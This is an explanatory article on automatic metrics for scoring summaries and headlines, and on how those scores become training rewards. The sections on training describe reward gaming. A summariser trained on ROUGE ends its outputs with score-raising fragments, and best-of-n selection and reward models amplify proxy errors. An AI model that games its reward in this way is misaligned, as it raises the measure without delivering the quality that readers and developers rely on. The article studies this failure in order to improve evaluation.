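# Reward model gaming and the limits of automatic evaluation for summaries and headlines

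## How summaries are scored, and how a score becomes a training target

Automatic summarisation turns a longer text, the source, into a shorter one that keeps its key information. A headline is the extreme case, a single line that has to give the gist and help a reader decide whether to open the article. Researchers who build summarisation programs mostly judge them with automatic metrics, which are programs that take in a summary, often with the source or a reference summary (one that a person wrote for the same text), and return a number. Human evaluation is generally more trusted, but it is slow and expensive, so researchers use the number as a substitute for readers' judgments.

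Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, sort the metrics into families. Some examine only the language of the summary, some measure its similarity to a reference summary, and others check its content against the source. The newest instruct a large language model to score the summary. The best-known metric, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference.

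Extractive summarisers copy sentences from the source, while abstractive ones write new sentences. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) collected output from 25 systems, of which 11 were extractive and 14 abstractive. Today's language models mostly reword. Copying rarely adds claims that aren't in the source, but the summary can still mislead by leaving things out. Reworded summaries read better but can introduce errors that aren't in the source.

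### Faithfulness, tone and audience fit

An invented medical news item shows how these errors differ. The source reads, "In a trial of 4,000 people over 70, the drug did not reduce deaths. It eased pain in some." An editor's reference summary reads, "The drug did not reduce deaths in older patients." Four programs each produce a competing summary.

| | Summary | Faithful to the source? | Tone like the source's? | Clear to a general reader? |
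|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Older patients who took the drug died as often as others. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | The drug did reduce deaths in older patients. | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | Shocking failure: drug leaves older patients to die. | Loosely | No | Yes |
| D | No all-cause mortality benefit in the geriatric cohort. | Yes | Yes | No |

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it. B fails because it drops one word from the reference. A passes, although a strict reader could object that "did not reduce" leaves room for an increase, and human raters often face small objections like this. Faithfulness is separate from truth about the world. If a larger trial later found that the drug does save lives, B would become true but would still be unfaithful to this source. Dai and colleagues point out that published definitions of factual consistency differ in their details, so raters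 disagree over summaries that are factual but not faithful.

Tone is how well the attitude and emotional force of the wording match the source. C's core claim is defensible, because the drug did fail to prevent deaths, but the source contains nothing shocking and doesn't describe anyone being left to die.

Audience fit is whether the intended readers can understand and use the summary. D would suit a hospital newsletter, but most newspaper readers would not understand "all-cause mortality", so we cannot judge its quality without knowing who will read it. Dai and colleagues make the same point about summaries of doctor-patient conversations, where "comprehensible" should mean something different for clinicians than for patients. They find that most existing studies overlook this. Some newer work addresses it, including *Information Satisfaction* (2026), which proposes measures of whether a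 summary contains the right information for a specific reader and nothing extraneous.

Raters commonly also score coverage, which is how much of the important content a summary keeps. The four rival summaries and the reference all fall short on coverage because none of them mentions the pain relief. A program that added it would have written a more informative summary, but one less similar to the reference.

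### Ratings and pairwise choices

People can record their judgement of a summary in two main ways. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, used both in a project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts.

In a rating, a person reads one summary and gives it a mark on a fixed scale. Stiennon and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 7 for each of four qualities: coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A short rubric, or written list of criteria, defined the marks. For accuracy, a summary could get a 7 only if it had no incorrect statements or misleading implications. Any unsupported statement limited it to a 5, and a summary that exactly contradicted the post got a 1. By that rubric, B gets a 1, and C probably misses a 7 because of what it implies. D would lose no marks for accuracy, but might lose some for coherence. There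 was no separate scale for tone or audience.

In a pairwise choice, a person sees two summaries of the same source and says which is better. The labellers for Stiennon and colleagues first wrote down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. They then rated, on a 9-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The instructions listed six considerations, generally in descending order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Style, the consideration closest to tone, came last.

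Choosing between two summaries is often easier than scoring each one, because labellers don't have to decide what separates a 5 from a 6. But a choice doesn't record the reason behind it. If a labeller picks A over B because B is false, and then A over D because D is full of jargon, the two records have exactly the same form, and a model trained on them has to infer the reasons. The judgements also have flaws, including haste and a preference for longer summaries, but researchers test every automatic metric against them.

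### Testing a metric against people

Meta-evaluation tests a metric by measuring how well its scores for a set of summaries agree with human judgements of the same summaries. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair.

Suppose a panel of general readers ranks the four summaries A, D, C, B, best first, and a metric ranks them B, A, D, C. Four summaries make six pairs. Readers and metric agree on three of them (A above D, A above C, D above C) and disagree on the three that involve B. Without ties, tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

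τ = (3 − 3) / 6 = 0

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 is the average for a random ordering. The metric in this example orders the three acceptable summaries correctly, but misplacing the false one lowers its tau to 0.

However, tau does not depend on which pairs are misordered. A metric that ranked the summaries A, D, B, C would score (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67, and so would one that ranked them D, A, C, B. An editor would hardly treat the two rankings as equal, because the first places a false statement above an overheated one, while the second only places jargon above plain English.

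Real scores often tie, and Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, use a version of tau that allows for it:

τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T) × (P + Q + U))

P is the number of pairs that the metric and the humans rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. T is the number of pairs tied only in the metric's scores, and U is the number tied only in the human scores. If the metric gave A and D the same score but otherwise matched the human ranking, tau would be 5 / √(6 × 5), or about 0.91.

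The choice of what to rank matters as much as the formula. A summary-level test ranks different summaries of one source, as above, and then averages the result over many sources. A system-level test first averages each program's scores over all the sources and then ranks the programs. The system-level test is usually easier to pass.

Averaging a metric's scores over many articles reduces random error. If the metric errs in both directions on single texts and the errors are independent, averaging over 100 articles makes the typical error ten times smaller. Deutsch and colleagues measured the effect on CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles with short human-written highlights. When they scored systems on all 11,490 test articles instead of only the 100 that people had judged, the variance of the system scores fell by around 99%, and the metrics' rankings of the systems hardly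 changed from one sample to the next. But averaging doesn't correct consistent errors, such as when a metric always overrates a particular kind of summary.

The other reason is that the programs in such a test tend to be far apart in quality, which makes most pairs easy to rank. Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE reached a tau of 0.45 on the human judgements in SummEval and 0.73 on those in REALSumm, which Bhandari and colleagues collected. When Deutsch and colleagues kept only the pairs whose ROUGE scores were within half a point of each other, about the improvement a typical paper reports, tau dropped to 0.08 on SummEval and 0.0 on REALSumm. They caution that these are best estimates, because few pairs were left and the human judgements may be too noisy to separate such close systems. Even so, a half-point gain in ROUGE is weak evidence that one summariser is better than another.

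Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, report correlations for whole systems and for single summaries that are not directly comparable, because the system-level figures use the average of four human ratings and the single-summary figures use the rating for consistency alone. The data come from SummEval, which holds 100 articles summarised by 16 systems, and the statistic is Spearman's, another rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. ROUGE-L, the variant based on the longest shared sequence of words, scores 0.39 at system level and only 0.139 on single summaries, which appears to confirm that single summaries are harder to score. MiniCheck, a program that checks each sentence of a summary against the source, scores 0.41 and 0.38. Measured against consistency at both levels, ROUGE-L scores −0.10 for systems and 0.139 for single summaries, so it no longer does better on systems.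 Raters also gave 81.6% of the summaries full marks for consistency, which leaves any metric little to rank.

There are also outright exceptions. For extractive systems on CNN/DailyMail, Bhandari and colleagues found that most metrics were better at comparing summaries than at comparing systems. MoverScore's correlation with human judgement was 0.05 for systems and 0.74 for summaries. Perhaps those systems were too alike for their averages to differ much.

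A correlation therefore describes only the texts on which it was measured, and a metric that works well on one kind of text may be useless on another. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of faithfulness metric correlated with human judgement at 0.45 to 0.59 on news but only −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 metrics on seven datasets from five domains and found that word-overlap scores had weak or negative correlations with human judgement. Task-specific metrics and language-model judges did substantially better, especially on linguistic quality.

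### Reporting, selecting and training

A mediocre metric does limited harm as long as people only report it. The summaries are written before they are scored, so a wrong score misleads readers of the results table without changing the summaries. The metric still gradually influences later systems somewhat, because research groups keep the ideas that raised the score and drop the rest.

Developers use metrics to filter training data and to choose among candidate summaries. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n summaries of the same source and developers keep the one with the highest score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* calls this perhaps the simplest way to optimise a proxy, which is any measurable score used in place of the quality people want. Nguyen and colleagues have a language model score a summary and then rewrite it until its lowest score passes a threshold.

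Picking the highest-scoring of several summaries can make a metric's errors more likely to reach the reader. Suppose a model produces a false summary like B once in every hundred tries, and the metric scores that summary above all the others. A reader who gets one summary at random sees the false one 1% of the time. With the same model, the chance rises to about 8% with best-of-8, 47% with best-of-64, and over 99% with best-of-512, the largest setting that Stiennon and colleagues list.

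Selection can only pick from what the model already writes, but training changes the model by making high-scoring wording more probable. A rare error that scores well can therefore become common, and the next round of samples comes from the changed model. Training also depends on the score of each individual summary, and a good system-level correlation does not guarantee that those scores are reliable.

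The score can be a fixed formula such as ROUGE, but more often now it comes from a model trained on human preferences, a method that Stiennon and colleagues did much to establish. They began with a language model trained to imitate human-written summaries. They sampled summaries from it and from other sources, showed labellers two summaries of the same post at a time, and recorded which one they preferred. They released 64,832 of these comparisons, called preference pairs. They used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each summary a number and predicts which of two summaries a person would prefer. The summariser, now called the policy, then wrote summaries, received that number as its reward, and was adjusted towards summaries with higher rewards, for a million rounds in the main runs. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output has moved from that of its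 starting model, kept its summaries close to the kind of text the reward model had seen. The process could then be repeated, with labellers comparing new summaries from the improved policy.

This loop is attractive because it needs no formula for a good summary. But during training, the reward model scores the policy's summaries in place of the labellers. In its summary of the project, OpenAI describes the reward model as only a proxy for human preferences, trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries.

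The general warning about such arrangements is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A proxy tracks quality among the texts people wrote before anyone was trying to raise it. Once a program is trained to raise the proxy, training favors texts that score well for any reason, including reasons unrelated to quality. Raising the proxy without raising the quality it stands for is reward gaming, which most papers call reward hacking, and it can happen without any intent on the program's part.

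Training on a proxy can still be useful. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, real quality usually improves early in training from human feedback, then gets worse while the proxy score keeps climbing. Training beyond that point is over-optimisation, which Stiennon and colleagues observed in their own summariser and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* later measured systematically. A metric can also become less reliable when summaries change for reasons other than training on that metric. In the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues ran, ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only imitated human writing, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback.

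## Scores that count words shared with a reference summary

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004, became the default automatic metric for summaries. It can compare a summary with several references, but it doesn't use the source text.

### How ROUGE works

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the summary and the reference share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words. Each occurrence in the reference can be matched only once, so repeating a word doesn't help. The count gives two fractions, which most papers combine into one score called F1:

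precision = shared n-grams / n-grams in the summary

recall = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × shared / (n-grams in the summary + n-grams in the reference)

ROUGE-L uses the same formulas on single words, but replaces the number of shared words with the length of the longest common subsequence. This is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

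The reference for the drug trial, "The drug did not reduce deaths in older patients", has nine words. B, the false summary, has eight, all of which are in the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 8 / (8 + 9) = 16/17, or 0.94. A, the true summary, has 11 words and shares only "older", "patients", "the" and "drug", so it scores 8/20, or 0.40. For ROUGE-2, the reference has eight word pairs. B has seven pairs and shares six, so it scores 12/15, or 0.80. A has ten and shares two, so it scores 4/18, or 0.22. The table gives all the F1 scores, counting "all-cause" as two words.

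| | Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True and clear | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| B | False | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| C | Sensational | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| D | True but full of jargon | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

B scores highest on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. On ROUGE-L, C also scores above A, because C happens to have "drug", "older" and "patients" in the same order as the reference. The tau with the general readers' ranking (A, D, C, B) is −0.33 for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, and −0.67 for ROUGE-L. Many researchers turn on stemming, which strips word endings so that "patient" matches "patients", but it changes nothing here because "died" and "deaths" have different stems.

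The missing "not" lowers B's scores so little because ROUGE gives every word the same weight. A summary that dropped "older" instead would only make the claim slightly too broad, yet it would get the same three scores as B. If a summary matches an n-word reference except for one missing word, its ROUGE-1 is 2(n − 1)/(2n − 1), so the penalty shrinks as summaries get longer. In a 50-word summary, reversing the main finding this way lowers ROUGE-1 by about 0.01.

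### Matching embeddings instead of words

ROUGE also penalises A for saying the same thing in different words. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, tried to fix this problem, which affects word-overlap metrics in general. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU, the standard overlap metric for machine translation, scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

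BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model such as BERT first converts each word, or piece of a word, into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The program then computes the cosine similarity between every word in the summary and every word in the reference, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Each word keeps only its best match in the other text:

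recall = average, over the reference words, of the best similarity to any summary word

precision = average, over the summary words, of the best similarity to any reference word

F1 combines precision and recall as before. Because raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range, Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version, (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change any ranking.

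This should help A, since "died" and "deaths" can now match in part, but B still scores high. Suppose B's eight words match their counterparts at 0.98, slightly below 1 because the context has changed, and the best match for "not" is 0.60 (both figures are invented). Then recall is (8 × 0.98 + 0.60) / 9, or 0.94, precision is 0.98, and F1 is 0.96. For A to beat B, its words' best matches would have to average about 0.96, which is unlikely for a sentence built so differently.

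An optional weighting could make the fault worse. It multiplies each word's match by −log of the share of references that contain the word, so rare words count more. If "not" appears in one reference in ten, it gets a third the weight of a word that appears in one in a thousand.

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on machine translation and image captions, where it agreed with human judgements better than existing metrics did. It also did better than those metrics on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. These experiments did not include summaries.

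### The SummEval comparison

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 automatic metrics with human ratings of summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. The paper gives the number of summarization systems as 16, but its table of ratings lists 17. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency (the paper's term for faithfulness), fluency and relevance. The experts reviewed their larger disagreements in a second round, which raised their agreement from 0.41 to 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement). The crowd workers' scores barely correlated with the experts', so the comparison uses only the experts' ratings.

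The table gives Kendall's tau between each metric's ranking of the systems and the experts' ranking. Each article had 11 reference summaries, while most studies use one per article.

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
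| BERTScore precision | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

ROUGE-3 does surprisingly well on consistency for a metric that ignores the source. Fabbri and colleagues suggest this is because most of the systems copied heavily. A system that copies long passages rarely states anything false, and it shares more three-word sequences with references written in similar language. The last row of the table supports this explanation because the average length of the passages copied from the article predicts consistency almost as well as ROUGE-3, without using any reference. Current language models reword much more, so ROUGE's success on consistency may not carry over to them.

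BERTScore F1 has almost no correlation with consistency. The recall version has a correlation of 0.66, but this may partly reflect length, since longer summaries match more of the reference and word count alone has a correlation of 0.43. On relevance, BERTScore F1 is about level with ROUGE-1. BERTScore therefore partly fixes the penalty for paraphrase, but these results give little reason to trust it to catch a false summary.

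### One reference, and often a poor one

A single reference records one writer's choice of content and wording. Suppose a program writes, "The drug did not reduce deaths in older patients, but it eased pain in some." This summary is more informative than the reference and faithful to the source. Its ROUGE-1 is 18/24, or 0.75, below B's 0.94, because the reference doesn't mention pain relief, so the extra words lower precision.

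A paraphrase can score higher when there are more references. If a second editor had written "Older patients who took the drug died as often as those who did not", A would score 0.80 against that version and B 0.45. But B would still score higher overall, by 0.94 to 0.80 if the program keeps each summary's best match and by 0.70 to 0.60 if it averages the two. If the program keeps the best match, a summary that nearly copies one reference gets a high score however many others there are.

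The references can also be bad summaries. The ones in CNN/DailyMail began as bullet points that accompanied the articles, and the people who built the dataset joined the points together into a paragraph. Fabbri and colleagues had their experts rate these references along with the systems' output:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
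| First three sentences of the article | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |

The references scored lower on every quality than summaries made by copying the opening of the article. Some included links and teasers for other stories. One, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ended with an instruction to click for more Manchester United news, and the experts gave it 2.0 for consistency. Another began "the incident occurred on april 7" without identifying the incident. The experts marked down anything the article did not support, so some of the details they penalized may have been true.

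A program that copied these references word for word would get a perfect ROUGE score, even though, judging by these ratings, readers would be better off with the article's first three sentences. BERTScore has the same weakness because it compares summaries with the same references.

ROUGE scores and readers' ratings of real systems can differ widely on this dataset. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) introduced a model that reworded more than its predecessors, with ROUGE scores "close to or above the state of the art". In SummEval, its ROUGE-1 was practically the same as that of the article's first three sentences (0.399 for both), and its ROUGE-L was higher (0.373 against 0.361). But the experts rated it lowest of any system on all four qualities, including 3.27 for consistency and 2.28 for coherence.

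Low ROUGE scores can also be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies in which people clearly preferred summaries from GPT-3, a language model that worked from instructions, even though these scored much lower on ROUGE than summaries from earlier models fine-tuned for the task. A model fine-tuned on a dataset learns the good and bad habits of its reference summaries, and summaries that share those habits get higher ROUGE scores.

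### Training a summariser on ROUGE

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), a team at Salesforce, tested what happens when a summariser is trained to maximise ROUGE. They first trained the model in the usual way, to predict each next word of the reference summary, and then trained it further with ROUGE-L as the reward. For every article, the model produced two summaries, one by sampling words according to their probabilities and one by always choosing the most likely word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less probable if it had the lower one. A third version combined this reward with next-word training.

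For the human evaluation, crowd workers compared summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles without knowing which model wrote each one. Five workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance. ROUGE scores here are multiplied by 100, as in most papers.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
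| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE scores and the lowest human ratings. The most common fault was a string of broken sentences at the end. One summary of a Formula 1 report began well but ended with "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the combined model's more readable summary of the same report scored 44.00. The fragments probably raised the score because ROUGE-L doesn't require matching words to be adjacent, so a stray "in" can lengthen the common subsequence. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

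Paulus and colleagues built the combined version because they expected some gaming, and it beat ordinary training on both ROUGE and human ratings. So a ROUGE reward can be useful when something else keeps the language natural. But in the paper's abstract, they report the record ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and then higher human ratings for "our model", although the two results come from different versions.

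In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in ROUGE's scores for single summaries, which training depends on. They used existing ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, with four machine summaries and the reference for each article. Five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of each summary from −1 to 1. The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2 and 0.27 for ROUGE-L.

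They also checked whether ROUGE could pick out good summaries, defined as those with an average rating of at least 0.5 that ranked in the top two of their group of five. Only 39% of the summaries ROUGE-1 picked were good, and it found 43% of the good ones. Ties aside, at most two summaries in five could qualify, so random picks could have been right up to 40% of the time, and ROUGE may have done little better than chance. Comparing whole summaries by their BERT embeddings, a cruder method than BERTScore, raised the share of correct picks only to 44%.

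Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward model on the ratings. It reached a correlation of 0.51, and 56% of its picks were right. They used it in place of ROUGE to train the part of a summariser that selects sentences, and left the part that rewrites them unchanged. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but the average human rating, on a scale of 1 to 3, rose from 1.75 to 2.20. Raters preferred the new version for 75% of the articles and the ROUGE-trained one for 15%. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only three raters and 20 articles. Stiennon and colleagues later compared ROUGE with a reward model on a much larger scale.

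In the same experiments, readers gave the lowest rating among three extractive systems to the one with the highest ROUGE score. Its summaries averaged 94.5 words and word pieces, about ten more than the others, and four of the 30 summaries contained redundant sentences. The extra length may have raised its score, since Böhm and colleagues cite earlier work showing that longer summaries get higher ROUGE F1 between 50 and 110 tokens. One of the systems readers rated higher had also been trained on ROUGE, so the choice of reward doesn't fully determine the result.

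### Why researchers still report ROUGE

Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that automatic metrics still dominate the evaluation of summaries, and ROUGE was among those they tested. Such papers mainly use ROUGE as a baseline for newer metrics. It also still appears in teaching material. For example, Google Cloud's undated sample page *Evaluate Summarization* works through the longest common subsequence of "police killed the gunman" and "police kill the gunman".

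There are good practical reasons to keep ROUGE. It takes very little computation, and the same settings always give the same score, so new results can be compared with old ones. Anyone can check which words produced a score, which is much harder with metrics based on embeddings or a language model. A sudden drop in the score on a fixed test set can alert developers to a fault such as cut-off output. Böhm and colleagues criticize ROUGE but accept that it ranks whole systems well when scores are averaged over many articles. The results of Deutsch and colleagues limit this to systems that are far apart. The case for ROUGE is strongest where the references are good and a summary is supposed to stay close to their wording. It is weakest for choosing between two summaries of the same article, where B would beat A every time.

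## Automatic checks of whether a summary is true to its source

ROUGE doesn't use the source, so it ranks B, the false summary of the drug trial, first. The metrics in this section compare a summary with its source and need no reference summary. One family checks whether the source implies each sentence of the summary. Another checks whether the source and summary give the same answers to questions, and a third checks whether the source supports each separate claim. These metrics mostly measure faithfulness, so they don't penalize D for its jargon.

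### Entailment between sentences

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two sentences and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. This is close to what a faithfulness check needs, but early attempts to use NLI models on summaries failed. One off-the-shelf model distinguished faithful summaries from unfaithful ones with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributes the failure to the length of the texts, because NLI models learn mostly from single sentences and the early experiments gave them whole articles and summaries. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that the source entailed a three-sentence summary, although the last sentence had no support. When Laban and colleagues compared the sentences in pairs, the highest probability for that last sentence was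 0.04.

Their simpler metric, SummaC-ZS, works in three steps:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences, and compute the entailment probability for every pair of a source sentence and a summary sentence.
2. For each summary sentence, keep the highest probability, which comes from the source sentence that supports it best.
3. Average these probabilities over the sentences of the summary.

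The drug-trial source has two sentences, and A and B have one each. With invented but plausible probabilities, the scores would be:

| | Entailed by the sentence on deaths | Entailed by the sentence on pain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| B (false) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A strict model might score A lower, but B should still come last.

Comparing single sentences can miss support for a summary that combines information from several source sentences. "The drug eased pain in some people over 70" is faithful, but the source gives the ages in one sentence and the pain relief in another, so neither sentence entails it alone. Laban and colleagues tried splitting the source into two-sentence blocks, but this made almost no difference on their news datasets.

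A second version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the probabilities for a summary sentence instead of only the highest. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal intervals, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a score. On six datasets of human-labelled summaries, SummaC-Conv reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, against 72.1% for SummaC-ZS and 69.4% for the best earlier method. Most tests of faithfulness checkers use this measure:

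balanced accuracy = ½ × (faithful summaries passed / all faithful summaries + unfaithful summaries flagged / all unfaithful summaries)

Balanced accuracy prevents a checker from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. In one of the six datasets, 90.6% of the summaries are faithful, so a checker that labeled every summary faithful would have an ordinary accuracy of 90.6% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

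### How an average hides an error

Suppose a longer summary of the trial contains four sentences that the source fully supports, plus B. If the checker judges every sentence correctly, the score is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.8

Suppose an automatic check scores a summary by averaging the probability that the source entails each sentence. A summary with four sentences scored at 1 and one scored at 0 because it reverses the main finding would average 0.8. It would rank above a summary with no errors whose five sentences are loosely worded and score 0.75 each. Adding five more sentences scored at 1 to the first summary would raise its average to 0.9 without removing the false claim. This is a particular worry when developers use entailment scores as a training reward.

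The strict alternative is to take the lowest sentence score, so one false sentence gives the whole summary a 0. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) note in *Averaging Bias* that faithfulness benchmarks generally assume this rule, but they found that the human labels often behave more like averages. They also measured how often five open-weight language models misjudged single sentences. The most accurate, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, while Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

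Such error rates make the strict rule hard to use on long summaries. If a checker wrongly flags one supported sentence in ten, and its mistakes are independent, a faithful summary of eight sentences has a 0.9⁸, or 0.43, probability of passing. Averaging the sentence scores reduces the effect of each checker mistake, but also of each real error in the summary. A list of the flagged sentences is more useful to an editor than either the strict result or the average.

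### Asking the source and the summary the same questions

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS, a metric based on the idea that a faithful summary and its source should give similar answers to the same questions. One program picks out names and key phrases in the summary and writes a question for each. A second program answers the questions, once from the summary and once from the source, and the metric compares the two sets of answers.

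For B, the first program might pick "deaths" and write, "What did the drug reduce in older patients?" The source has no answer to this question, so the correct result doesn't match "deaths" and B fails. But a question-answering model that looks for the closest passage could find "the drug did not reduce deaths" and return "deaths", in which case B would pass.

A could fail for the opposite reason. The program might turn the phrase "Older patients who took the drug" into the question "Who died as often as others?" A good answer from the source is "people over 70". The two answers describe the same people but share no words, so a comparison based on shared words would give A no credit. A poorly built version of this metric could wrongly score B higher, as ROUGE did.

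Later work focused on these weak points. Both *QuestEval* (2021) and *TRUE* (2022) describe systems that can return "unanswerable" or "no answer". In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared the components and found that how a metric writes questions and decides whether they are answerable matters especially. Their improved metric beat earlier question-based ones by 14% on average on the SummaC datasets, and beat the best entailment metric. Combining the two approaches improved results further, which suggests that they catch partly different errors.

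*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes question-based metrics as easier to interpret than entailment scores, because a failed question shows an editor which words are wrong. However, question-based metrics are slow. On the same hardware, Laban and colleagues processed about 430 documents a minute with SummaC and between 20 and 40 with two question-based metrics.

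### Checking claims one by one

A single sentence can contain both true and false claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a language model's one-sentence summary of a broadcast discussion about flight delays. According to the summary, some airlines say they can't control the weather or labour problems, and experts disagree. That makes four claims, two about what airlines say and two about what experts dispute. One is false, because the expert in the broadcast accepted that airlines can't control the weather and objected only to the excuse about labour.

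A claim-level checker can use a language model to split each sentence into such claims and then test each claim against the source. The sentence passes only if all its claims pass. B fails on its one central claim, that the drug reduced deaths. A splits into two claims, that older patients took the drug and that they died as often as others, and both should pass. The number of checks grows quickly with length. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contained 26 to 41 claims, each of which needed checking against five documents.

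MiniCheck is a small model trained to check a whole sentence without splitting it first. For its training data, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim, which supported the fact only when combined, and then wrote a document containing them. Removing one of the two sentences produced a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. Training on these documents taught the model to combine evidence from different places, which SummaC-ZS can't do.

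The project also assembled LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets in which people marked whether a document supports a statement. Four of the datasets contain summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent, with the average over all ten datasets.

| | CNN/DailyMail news | XSum news | Media interviews | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 51.1 | 61.5 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 67.9 |
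| QAFactEval | 54.3 | 62.1 | 61.3 | 65.7 | 66.5 |
| MiniCheck (largest version) | 69.9 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 77.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 75.3 |

MiniCheck scored within a point of GPT-4 and cost about $0.24 to run on the whole test set, compared with $107 for GPT-4. But even an average accuracy of 75% means that the error rates for supported and unsupported statements add up to 50 percentage points.

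Splitting sentences into claims before checking them did not clearly help. It raised GPT-4's average by 0.3 points, lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, and made checking two to four times as expensive. These results may not apply to every checker, and splitting still shows which part of a sentence is wrong.

### Why accuracy falls on better summaries

Most of the early labelled datasets contain summaries from programs that nobody would use today. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine of these datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the kind of model that wrote them. The oldest group came from models that predate the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The newest came from BART, PEGASUS and T5, which were then the strongest summarisers. On CNN/DailyMail, balanced accuracy was:

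| | Oldest models | Early Transformers | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 |

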